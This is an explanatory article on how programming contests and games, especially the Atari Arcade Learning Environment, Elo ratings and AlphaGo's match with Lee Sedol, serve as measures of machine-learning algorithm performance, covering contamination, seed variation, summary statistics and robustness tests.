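# Programming contests and games as measures of algorithm performance in machine learning

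## What a contest or game score is meant to show

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which programs get better at a task through data or experience, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Researchers have long tested new methods on games such as chess, Go and video games, and more recently they have often used programming contests as well. They treat a program's score or rank as evidence of something broader, such as the quality of the learning method, an ability to plan, or competence at writing software. Most disputes about such results are about whether the score or rank supports the broader claim.

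Early work focused on chess, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1, and its successor AlphaZero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. Video games became a common test in the 2010s, and researchers later began using programming contests to test language models.

### Why researchers borrow games and contests

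Games have fixed rules, so two laboratories that implement chess implement the same test. Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, a chapter for the OECD, describes games as usually a "closed world", in which a short tutorial can cover every object and every legal move, leaving out only how to play well. Games also need no judge to score them. By contrast, in a contest where programs design levels for the game Angry Birds, human judges rate how much fun each level is, and the organisers let them decide what "fun" means.

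Games are also fast to run. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) reports that the version of Super Mario Bros. used in the Mario AI Competition could run a couple of hundred games per second, whereas experiments with robots are slow and expensive. Games and contests also come with a range of difficulty, since games have levels and opponents of varying strength, and contests mix easy problems with hard ones. People's past results provide a reference level, which researchers sometimes build into the score by setting random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%.

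The closed world of a game is also a weakness. Cohn notes that real life has no strict turn-taking or list of legal moves, and a program that plays one game superbly may be useless at another. For this reason, *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (Togelius, 2016) argued for general video game playing as a test. In the competition that grew out of this idea, entrants' programs play ten new games that only the organisers know.

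### The terms

An *environment* is a game or simulator that gives a program a state, accepts an action and returns the next state, often with a reward. Super Mario Bros. becomes an environment when a program can read the screen and press the buttons. An *agent* is a program that chooses the actions, such as a finished Mario player. A *learning algorithm* produces an agent from data or experience. AlphaZero's self-play procedure, for example, produced one agent for Go and another for chess. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems on which a model scores a point for each answer that exactly matches the correct one.

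Two more terms came into use with language models. A *harness* is the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its memory, gives it tools and submits its answers. A chess harness might describe the board in text and prompt the model again whenever it proposes an illegal move. Changing only the harness can change the score. *Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses while answering, as when it writes a thousand candidate programs and submits the most promising one.

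A *hidden test* consists of cases that entrants cannot see before scoring. In some contests on Kaggle, a competition platform that Google owns, entrants submit their models and the platform runs them on secret data with no network access. *Contamination* is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. A model trained on a published exam and its answer key may pass by reproducing memorised answers. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, report that every major language model they had tested showed detailed knowledge of Kaggle's standard test sets. They propose treating a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. This strict rule favours the kind of contest hosted by Kaggle, where they worked, but their observation about the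 test sets does not depend on it.

One way to avoid contamination is *prospective evaluation*, which tests a system before the problems or their solutions are public. In CAFA 5, a biology contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings.

*Construct validity* is how well a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high AIME score is poor evidence that a language model can handle large numbers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of the ability in question.

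Sometimes a score reflects no relevant ability. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest to find artificial signals in radio-telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of their labels without resetting the timestamps, so entrants could predict the labels from the file metadata.

### Competitions, benchmarks and prizes

Cohn describes a benchmark as a dataset on which researchers evaluate different techniques. Its users don't have to produce it themselves, and they can compare their results with earlier ones, but it tends to direct research towards improving the benchmark score and away from AI in general. In a competition, someone other than the makers of the systems sets the task, many teams enter, and they often meet afterwards to discuss what worked. Sculley and colleagues' definition also requires the teams to be independent and to work in parallel within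 a fixed period, so they all work on the task while it is new. Competition test sets often become benchmarks later, when the task is no longer new.

Competitions are costly to organise, and their difficulty is hard to judge in advance. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, programs must work out which noun a pronoun refers to in sentences where the answer depends on common sense. At the 2016 contest, no program did well enough in the preliminary round to reach the main round. By 2020, the best language models scored around 90% on a standard set of such sentences. A test reaches *saturation* when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This test went from too hard to nearly saturated, with only a short period in between when it was useful for comparing systems.

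For prizes, Cohn takes over five principles from the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber:

- Occasionality: the organisers pay out when an entry deserves it, with no automatic annual award.
- Flexibility: the judges can apply the spirit of the rules over the letter.
- Transparency: the public can inspect and replicate the result.
- Absoluteness: the winner has to meet a set standard, and being the best entrant is not enough.
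- Reasonableness: the goal lies beyond the current state of the art, but not impossibly far beyond. An over-ambitious goal, Shieber told Science (2015), would be "like setting an X prize for space flight in da Vinci's era".

When interpreting contest results, it matters most whether a measure is absolute or relative to the other entrants. Someone comes first in every annual contest, however weak the field, so a rank is informative only with a description of who else entered. The number of problems solved does not depend on the other entrants, but it does depend on how hard the problems were that year.

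### Three uses of a result

Researchers use game and contest results to compare learning algorithms, to show that a threshold can be reached, and to track progress over time. A result may be good evidence for one of these purposes but almost useless for another.

To show that one learning algorithm is better than another at a video game, researchers have to give both the same training data or amount of play, the same computing budget and comparable tuning effort. Otherwise, a difference in any of these could explain the difference in scores. Chance also affects scores, because the same algorithm produces agents of different strength when started from different random numbers. A fair comparison therefore trains several agents with each algorithm and reports the spread. Published work often omits this kind of analysis. Of the 445 articles on language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues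 reviewed, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The differences in the other articles may well be real, but it is hard for readers to tell.

Heavy reuse of a benchmark has harmed such comparisons less than one might fear. Sculley and colleagues cite research on ImageNet, a much-used collection of labelled photographs, in which image classifiers kept almost the same rank order when researchers tested them on new pictures. This is reassuring for models with a known training set, but much less so for language models, because the internet text they are trained on may include the test.

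Showing that something can be done at all is in some ways easier, because one well-documented success is enough, whatever resources it took. The AI researcher Drew McDermott told students in 1996 that computers would not be able to challenge the best chess players for many years. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that one match had proved him wrong. Repeated training runs and equal budgets were not needed to show this. A claim of this kind does need a criterion fixed beforehand, an opponent or problem set of known difficulty, no earlier access to the answers, and a clear account of any human help. Such a success also supports few other conclusions. If two players are equally strong and draws are impossible, each has a 6/32 chance, or about 19%, of winning at least four games out of five. AlphaGo's 4–1 win showed that a program could beat one of the world's best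 players in a match, but taken alone it was weak evidence of how much stronger the program was.

Tracking progress requires a consistent scale, which is hard to maintain. Contamination and saturation gradually make an unchanging test less informative. If the organisers replace the problems, scores may rise only because the new ones are easier. Sculley and colleagues accept that drawback, and would give up exact reproducibility to keep tests free of leaks. A partial remedy is to run some older systems on each new test along with the new systems. Anyone drawing a trend line also has to record the harness and the test-time compute, or a tenfold increase in computation per answer will look like a better model.

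### Elo ratings

For games between two players, the usual scale is the Elo rating, which the chess master and physicist Arpad Elo devised. It is a number inferred from wins, draws and losses, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent rating − own rating) / 400))

A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 76%. With a 400-point advantage, the expected score is about 91%. A draw counts as half a win, so a score of 76% over a hundred games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. After each game or event, the rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. The rating regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), set that constant at 10 for established top players, so a win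 over an equally rated opponent adds 5 points.

In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg checked the Elo formula against about 2.1 million human games and nearly 100,000 games between chess programs. The formula was largely accurate for the human games, apart from an advantage for White worth about 35 points. Human players scored slightly less than predicted against much weaker opponents, while favourites in the games between programs scored more than predicted.

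The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would change no prediction, so a rating has meaning only relative to the pool of players in which it arose. FIDE calls its scale "an arbitrary one". *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) converts a FIDE rating of 1500 to about 1277 in the American system, and 2400 to 2468. Ratings can also change when play does not. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced a one-time increase for all players rated between 1000 and 2000, which did not reflect any improvement in their chess. The programs in Berg's sample had ratings of up to 3,496, earned against other programs, so one cannot predict a match against Magnus Carlsen simply by subtracting his rating of 2,872. The same caution applies to the ratings that language models receive on Codeforces, a programming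 contest site.

Ratings based on few games are imprecise. Fifteen wins in twenty games imply an advantage of about 190 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20 to 360. With 150 wins in 200 games, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 135 to 245. A player who wins every game has no definite rating because the formula would require an infinite gap. FIDE's table uses a notional 800 points in this case.

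### Four questions to ask of any result

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo proposed 18 facets for describing AI benchmarks and competitions, and used the facets to rate 36 of them. Four questions cover most of what matters for game and contest results.

1. What exactly did the organisers score? A match played by one trained agent is evidence about that agent. It becomes evidence about the learning algorithm only when several agents from the same algorithm have played. A language model with a harness, tools and a large budget of test-time compute is a whole system, and the score belongs to the combination.
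2. Against whom? The comparison may be with random play, other programs, ordinary members of a website or world champions.
3. Under which conditions? Time limits, hardware, internet access, the information each side receives and the number of permitted submissions can all decide a result.
4. Over how many trials? This covers games, training runs and problems, and also attempts per problem. A *single-sample score*, the average when a model gives one answer per problem without retries or selection, can be far below the score for the best of many attempts.

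Deep Blue's win over Kasparov supports only a limited claim. IBM entered a whole system, including special-purpose chips and a team that could adjust the program between games, so the match did not test one search algorithm against another. The only opponent was Kasparov, the best player in the world. He had not seen the new version's games, while IBM's team could study games from his whole career. Deep Blue won the six-game match 3½–2½. FIDE's table converts that 58% score to a rating gap of 57 points, but six games are too few to establish even which side was stronger.

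## Atari games as a test suite for learning algorithms

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is a software package through which programs can play old Atari video games. Researchers use it to test one learning algorithm on dozens of games, whereas Deep Blue was a single system that played one game against one opponent. Researchers usually run the algorithm from scratch on each game, which produces a separate agent every time, so the agent that plays Pong typically cannot play anything else. They then measure how well the agents score overall, so an Atari result is normally a claim about the algorithm rather than about any one agent.

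### The environment and its original rules

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) sets three conditions for a test of general ability. The tasks should be varied, each should be interesting enough to resemble something an agent might face in practice, and someone independent should have created them, so that researchers cannot design tasks that suit their own methods. Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, met all three. Companies had released more than 500 of them for human players, including shooters, sports, puzzles and adventures. The console is also simple, with 128 bytes of working memory, so a modern computer can run a game at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the normal speed.

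An emulator, a program that imitates the console, runs the original game code. The agent receives the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and returns one of 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button). The reward is usually the change in the game's score since the previous frame. An episode is one playthrough, from reset to game over. Some games need a time limit. In Tennis, for example, an agent that never serves can go on forever without losing points.

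The original rules separated games for tuning from games for testing. Researchers were to choose an algorithm's settings, such as how fast it learns, on five games: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They would then run it, ideally only once, on 50 other games that Bellemare and colleagues had drawn at random from a list of 123. The split immediately helped show that DISCO, a method that detected objects on the screen, generalized poorly. It did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones.

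In these first experiments, learning agents beat simple baselines, such as random play or always pressing the same button, on 40 of 55 games. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the best policy was to do nothing and so lose no points.

### From DQN to the benchmarks of 2026

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards, and deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network. Atari games became the field's standard test through DQN (deep Q-network), a DeepMind algorithm. Its network takes in recent frames and estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, and the algorithm corrects the estimates as rewards arrive. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the 2013 version played seven games and beat an expert human on Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but scored far below humans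 on Seaquest, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. A later version played above human level on 29 of 49 games.

Some later work pursued the highest possible scores. *Agent57: Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark* (2020) introduced an algorithm whose agents beat the human reference score on all 57 games in the standard set. Other work studied how much an algorithm can learn from little experience. The Atari 100k benchmark, for example, gives an agent 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games. Because the emulator repeats each action for four frames, this is 400,000 frames per game, or just under two hours of play at normal speed.

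The suite is still heavily used. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, describe ALE as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning. They rebuilt more than 45 of its games to run on graphics processors, where an agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour. *JEDI* (2026) used the 26 games of Atari 100k to test an algorithm that learns a predictive model of each game. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) used the same games to test streaming algorithms, which learn from each observation as it arrives. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) applied Atari's human-normalised score to a physical test platform, where training for Atari's usual 200 million frames would be impractical.

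### The human-normalised score

Raw scores from different games are not comparable. A good score in Pong is 20, and a good score in Seaquest runs to tens of thousands. Researchers therefore rescale each game so that random play counts as 0% and a human reference as 100%:

human-normalised score = (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The random and human scores usually used to normalise Atari results date from the DQN work of 2015. The human scores are averages for professional players. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists both sets of scores for the 26 games of Atari 100k. In Breakout, the random score is 1.7 and the human score is 30.5. *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduced an algorithm of that name, reports an average Breakout score of 17 on Atari 100k. The normalised score is therefore (17 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or 53%.

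The same algorithm scored 1,183 in Alien, which rescales to 14%, and 75 in Boxing, which rescales to 624%. The human reference in Boxing is only 12 points above random play, so small differences in points become large percentages, and the two results don't show that the algorithm is 45 times better at Boxing than at Alien. A perfect Boxing score of 100 would be about 830%, while games with no practical ceiling can produce percentages in the thousands. Rescaling sets random play to 0% and the human reference to 100% in every game, but a gain of 100 percentage points may be trivial in one game and very hard in another.

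### How the summary can decide the winner

Few readers can make sense of 57 separate scores, so most papers condense them into one number. Suppose an algorithm gets normalised scores of 0, 20, 50, 80, 100, 150, 300 and 4,000% on eight games. The mean is 4,700/8, or 587.5%. The median, halfway between the two middle scores, is 90%. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Here that leaves 50, 80, 100 and 150, which average 95%.

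The mean suggests an algorithm almost six times as good as a human, although it falls short of the human reference on half the games. Nearly all of that mean comes from one game. With two more invented algorithms for comparison, each summary picks a different winner:

| Algorithm | Normalised scores on eight games (%) | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 20, 50, 80, 100, 150, 300, 4,000 | **587.5** | 90 | 95 |
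| B | 40, 60, 80, 95, 105, 140, 200, 250 | 121.25 | 100 | **105** |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150 | 81.25 | **115** | 90 |

Algorithm C learns nothing at all on three games, and its median does not show it.

A single game can distort an algorithm's mean score. In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues noticed that one of their methods had a dramatically better mean than the others entirely because of the game Zaxxon. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found that two later algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had normalised scores above 5,000% on James Bond, which raised their means. When they compared eight algorithms after 200 million frames of training, the ranking depended on which summary statistic they used. Recent algorithms had typically improved on average, but seemed to do worse on the games where agents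 were still below the human reference score.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores pooled from all runs on all games. One extreme game cannot dominate it, and it varies less than the median from one set of training runs to another. However, an algorithm can fail completely on up to a quarter of the pooled results without any penalty. In Atari, these failures are often on games that demand long exploration before the first reward, such as Montezuma's Revenge, and those games are arguably the most interesting. The optimality gap does count such failures. It is the average shortfall below 100%, with any score above 100% counting as no shortfall, and it is 31 percentage points for algorithm A, 16 for B and 38 for C. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which avoids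 choosing a single number.

### Why published scores were often not comparable

By 2017 hundreds of papers had used ALE, and many had followed different rules. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the differences. Most were harmless in isolation, but researchers often ignored them when comparing their scores with published ones.

The most serious problem was that the games were deterministic. The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so a game always started in the same state, and the same button presses always led to the same result. A program could get a high score by memorising a sequence of presses, without reacting to the screen. To demonstrate this, some of the same researchers had written the Brute, a program that records every sequence it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally makes a random change.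 In an earlier test it had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At every frame there is a 25% chance that the environment ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. The disturbance is small, since a frame lasts a sixtieth of a second and a new action arrives two or more frames late only one time in sixteen. But a memorised sequence fails once the game no longer matches the recording, whereas an agent that responds to the screen can correct itself. Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and DQN on the five tuning games for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. Without them, the Brute outscored DQN in both Space Invaders and Asterix. With them, the Brute's average in Space Invaders fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's went from 673 to 687. In Asterix the Brute's average fell from 6,909 to 308 and DQN's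 only from 3,501 to 3,123.

Other researchers had tried to solve the problem by varying the start of each episode. DQN's evaluation, for example, began with a random number of steps in which the agent did nothing. This defeats the simplest memorisation, except in Freeway, where the waiting has no effect. Everything after the start remains deterministic, and methods like Brute still do well.

Researchers also treated lost lives differently. In games that give the player several lives, DQN's training ended an episode whenever the agent lost one. This signals that losing a life is bad, which the agent would otherwise have to learn from the score. Other researchers ended episodes only at game over. Machado and colleagues recommend waiting until game over, because ending an episode at each lost life uses extra information about the game and has doubtful benefit.

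Training budgets varied even more. The first ALE experiments gave each agent 5,000 training episodes. Better players survive longer in many games, so an algorithm that learned quickly also received more data, which exaggerated its lead. Counting frames is fairer, and 200 million became the usual number, equivalent to about 38 days of continuous play. Some algorithms used far more. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 averaged 3,094 points in Alien after 1 billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion, the equivalent of 47 years of play. With the usual reference values, these scores are 42% and 3,662% of human level. The paper's own algorithm, MEME, reached 41,049 points, or 592%, after 200 million frames. A table listing only final scores would put Agent57 far ahead of MEME on this game, although MEME learned much more from each frame. ALE does not enforce a budget, so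 researchers have to keep to one and report it themselves, while the organisers of some later competitions enforced one.

Per-game tuning undermines the purpose of the suite. Some researchers chose settings using all the games, including those meant for testing, and some optimised the settings separately for each game. The resulting scores reflect both the algorithm and an expert's search for good settings. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) showed that such tuning can hide an algorithm's weaknesses, using six small control tasks that are much simpler than Atari games. A DQN-type algorithm looked reliable when its settings were tuned for each task, but did worse than random play on two of the tasks when it had to use one setting for all six.

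Finally, researchers disagreed about which agent to score. An algorithm's performance can rise and then collapse during training, and DQN's evaluation used the best agent found during training. Machado and colleagues recommend averaging scores over the final training episodes, so that a collapse counts against the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues found a case where the choice reversed a published comparison. CURL had appeared better than DER, an older algorithm, but CURL's score was the maximum over evaluations during training. When they scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one.

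Evaluation settings still vary despite the introduction of sticky actions. JEDI used the customary Atari 100k version of the games, which has no sticky actions, while several other recent studies have switched them on. Scores from the two settings are not directly comparable.

### Variation between seeds

Some training runs turn out better than others by chance, depending on the *seed*, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. The seed determines, among other things, the network's initial state and the random actions the agent tries early on. A bad start can leave an agent stuck with a poor strategy.

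In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents with three common algorithms on five games, using ten random seeds for each combination, and then had each of the 150 agents play its game 100 times. In Space Invaders, the pooled scores of one algorithm's ten agents formed two separate clusters. In Q\*bert, the scores of individual agents also formed two clusters. Agents trained with A2C averaged 2,425 points in Q\*bert, but very few games ended near that score. In Breakout, agents trained with PPO, another common algorithm, averaged 209.3 points with a standard error of only 3.2, but their scores in individual games covered almost the whole range possible on the first level.

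Scores vary both between games played by one agent and between agents trained with different seeds. Measuring the first kind of variation only requires the finished agent to play more games, while measuring the second requires training new agents from scratch. Clary and colleagues recommend reporting the full distribution of scores for a few seeds. They also warn against training several agents and publishing only the best one's score, since that score usually reflects luck as well as skill. Their experiment used the games without sticky actions, so the numbers might differ under the newer rules.

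Agarwal and colleagues measured how this variation between training runs affects published comparisons. They took five algorithms from the Atari 100k literature and trained each 100 times on each of the 26 games, producing 13,000 agents. Each agent's score was its average over 100 episodes. Papers on this benchmark had mostly used three or five runs, occasionally ten or twenty. Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly drew small random groups from their 100 runs to see what papers with that few runs would have reported.

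The medians varied widely. Several published medians were far above or below what the algorithm achieves on average, and in one case the published order of two algorithms was probably wrong. The median also has a systematic error when there are few runs. For SPR, the strongest of the five algorithms, the expected median was 3 percentage points higher with five runs than with 100, while its true lead over a rival was only 8 points. An estimated 50 to 100 runs are needed for a reliable median on this benchmark. Even two sets of 100 SPR runs could differ by up to 20%.

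Hardly anyone can afford that. Five runs on 50 or more games under the standard 200-million-frame protocol take more than 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend getting more out of the runs one has, by reporting the interquartile mean with a 95% *stratified bootstrap* interval. The calculation goes like this:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there are, at random and with repeats allowed. With five runs, one draw might be runs 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5.
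2. Compute the interquartile mean over the drawn runs of all games.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

"Stratified" means that the draws for each game come only from that game's runs. When Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against 200 runs of one algorithm, the intervals were good with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The interval accounts for random variation between training runs but not for the choice of games, so it doesn't show how the algorithm would do on 26 different ones.

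Patterson and colleagues measured how often too few runs lead to a wrong conclusion in small control tasks. They ran four algorithms 250 times for every setting to establish the correct ranking, then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs. With three runs, between 7% and 54% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly, depending on the task. With 30 runs, the error rate was still 22% on the worst task, and with 100 it was at most 1%. These percentages do not carry over to Atari, but nothing suggests that such errors are less likely there.

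Papers now report variation between runs better than they used to. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says, "Reporting one seed is not evaluation. It is an anecdote." *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports the mean, median, interquartile mean and optimality gap, all with stratified bootstrap intervals. *NASDAQ* uses five seeds and gives an interval for every game, but the intervals can be wide. For SPR on Bank Heist, the average is 180 and the interval runs from 34 to 432. With five seeds, a claim that one algorithm beats another across the whole suite may hold up, but a claim about a single game often won't. Language models also vary from run to run, so the same caution applies to them.

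### What happens when the game changes

Even if the score is accurate, it is unclear what skill it reflects, because the agent is trained and tested on the same game.

One early check used Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. DQN's developers had suggested that strong agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and clears many bricks at once. In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the game so that they could set up any position, and trained two agents with PPO. The better one averaged 777 points, more than 25 times the usual human reference. They then gave the agents walls with a tunnel that was complete except for one brick, covering every possible placement, and ran 30 trials of each. An agent that understood tunnels should have aimed for the remaining brick, but these agents kept sending the ball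 to their habitual spots, one to the right side and the other to the centre column. They did much better at returning balls launched at angles they may never have met in training. The high score therefore reflected a robust ability to return the ball, but no general grasp of tunnels.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this approach to many games. Their tool, HackAtari, changes a game by overwriting parts of the console's memory while the game runs. They tested 32 modifications across 17 games, with one to four per game. Most modifications made the game easier or only changed how it looked. The agents had trained on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames, and got no further training. They played 30 episodes per setting, ten for each of three seeds, with sticky actions on. The table gives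 interquartile means of the raw scores for PPO and for IMPALA, an algorithm that trains on experience from many copies of a game at once.

| Game and modification | PPO, original → modified | IMPALA, original → modified |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, all enemies removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
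| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks coloured red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's position is a good indicator of the ball's height. Earlier work by members of the same group found that agents learn to rely on it. When the opponent stops moving, its paddle no longer indicates the ball's height, and the PPO agent goes from winning easily to losing badly, although the ball is still visible.

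Kangaroo is harder to interpret. The player, a mother kangaroo, has to reach her joey but also scores points for punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that agents concentrate on the punching and neglect the rescue. Removing the monkeys removes those points, so some drop in score is expected. A score of zero is still striking, because the fruit and the joey remain and nothing blocks the player. Machado and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what a person would consider the aim of the game.

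To check that the changes were easy for people, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 participants online and assigned each of them one of 15 games. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes as a test, and then played a modified version for 15 minutes. Average human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

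The comparison favours people in two ways. People always played the modified version last, so practice may explain part of their improvement. They could also learn during those 15 minutes, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. A fairer test would let the agents keep training on the modified game and measure how quickly they recovered. But neither advantage explains why an agent that has played the equivalent of 38 days of Breakout stops hitting the ball when it turns red.

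IMPALA's interquartile mean across the modified games stayed above the expert human reference despite its losses, and some scores rose sharply, such as IMPALA's in Asterix. Agents that receive a list of objects and positions instead of raw pixels coped well with colour changes, but most still struggled when the rules changed. The study's title is broader than its evidence, and a footnote narrows "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to such simplifications. The results support the more limited conclusion that these agents had learned one exact version of a game, often using cues that only happened to coincide with success.

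Delfosse and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with PPO agents on 15 games in their rebuilt version of the suite. Several of them also worked on HackAtari, so this was not quite an independent replication, but it used different software and more diverse modifications.

### What the scores support

ALE is good at measuring how well an algorithm learns from reward, on varied tasks, within a fixed budget. If two algorithms get the same number of frames, the same settings on all games, sticky actions and enough seeds, a clear difference in their interquartile means is good evidence that one of them learns better on this kind of task. The HackAtari results do little to undermine this use of ALE, because an algorithm can be better at learning Pong even if what its agents learn is narrow.

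Comparisons between different kinds of systems need more care. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models that process both images and text on 20 Atari games, with ten 30-second runs per game. The game paused while a model was computing its next moves. The study also tested reinforcement-learning agents on the 16 games for which trained agents were publicly available, and they placed first on 14. Each of those agents had trained on the one game it played, while models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 received written instructions and a short record of recent play. Game-specific training produced better players than general training did for the models tested, but because only the agents had practised the games, the result does not show which approach learns better.

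How an algorithm compares with human play depends heavily on which human is the reference. Bellemare and colleagues' original reference was a beginner who had never played an Atari game and who averaged 156 points in Seaquest. The professional reference now in use is 42,055. In Machado and colleagues' test without sticky actions, DQN scored 1,397, which is about 2,700% measured against the beginner and about 3% against the professional. The professional figure is an average, not a record, so an agent that passes it is not necessarily better than the best human players.

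A score of 100% also does not mean that an agent learns as fast as a person. People come to a game already knowing about balls, ladders and enemies, as Bellemare and colleagues pointed out, and they may not be trying to maximise points. An agent starts without that knowledge and makes up for it with experience. Blüml and colleagues' participants practised for at most a quarter of an hour before their test, whereas a standard agent trains on 38 days' worth of frames. The Atari 100k budget of just under two hours narrows that difference, but results under it are much more uneven. NASDAQ's agents score far above the human reference in Boxing but reach only 14% of it in Alien.

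## Go: superhuman ratings and exploitable weaknesses

Atari results mostly compare learning algorithms, whereas in the best-known Go results, one program, with particular hardware and thinking time, beat one person. Researchers summarise such a program's strength as an Elo rating, often far above any human's. A short match gives little evidence of how large the program's lead is, and even a precise rating may not predict results against an opponent who plays very differently from those used to calculate it.

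In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it.

### The match against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. One network, which DeepMind first trained on games by human experts, suggested moves, and another estimated who was winning. The search follows promising sequences of moves, evaluates the positions they lead to and uses the results to decide which sequences to explore next.

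In October 2015 an early version of AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a much stronger opponent, and most observers expected him to win. Lee recalled in *8 years later* that he had expected an easy victory himself. Lee and AlphaGo played five games in Seoul in March 2016. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods. AlphaGo ran on 48 of Google's specialised chips, spread over many machines.

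AlphaGo won the first three games and the fifth. In the fourth, Lee played a move, move 78, that neither the program nor the commentators had predicted. AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% when it replied, but eight moves later its estimate fell sharply. It played a series of bad moves and eventually resigned.

Fortune (2016) contrasted the 4–1 result with earlier computer victories, which it attributed to rote learning or to calculating every possible move. Chess programs do not calculate every possible move either. Fortune also reported the view of Go masters that their game requires creativity and intuition. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), writing as head of DeepMind, said that the win came a decade before many experts had thought possible and was a sign that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems.

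The match proved that a program could beat one of the world's best players. It didn't test intuition, because a win doesn't show how the winner found the moves. The claim about science depends on what researchers later achieved with related methods.

### How large a lead five games can establish

Four wins in five games is a score of 80%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.8/0.2), or about 240 points. To see how uncertain that is, suppose AlphaGo had the same chance p of winning each game, independently of the others. The 95% interval contains the values of p that are reasonably compatible with the result:

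- At the lower end, four or more wins would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 28%.
- At the upper end, four or fewer wins would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − p⁵ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 99.5%.

In Elo terms, the interval runs from about −160 to more than +900 points. The result is therefore compatible with AlphaGo being clearly weaker than Lee, or so much stronger that Lee would win one game in 200. The assumption of a constant chance of winning is also doubtful, because Lee was learning about his opponent during the match.

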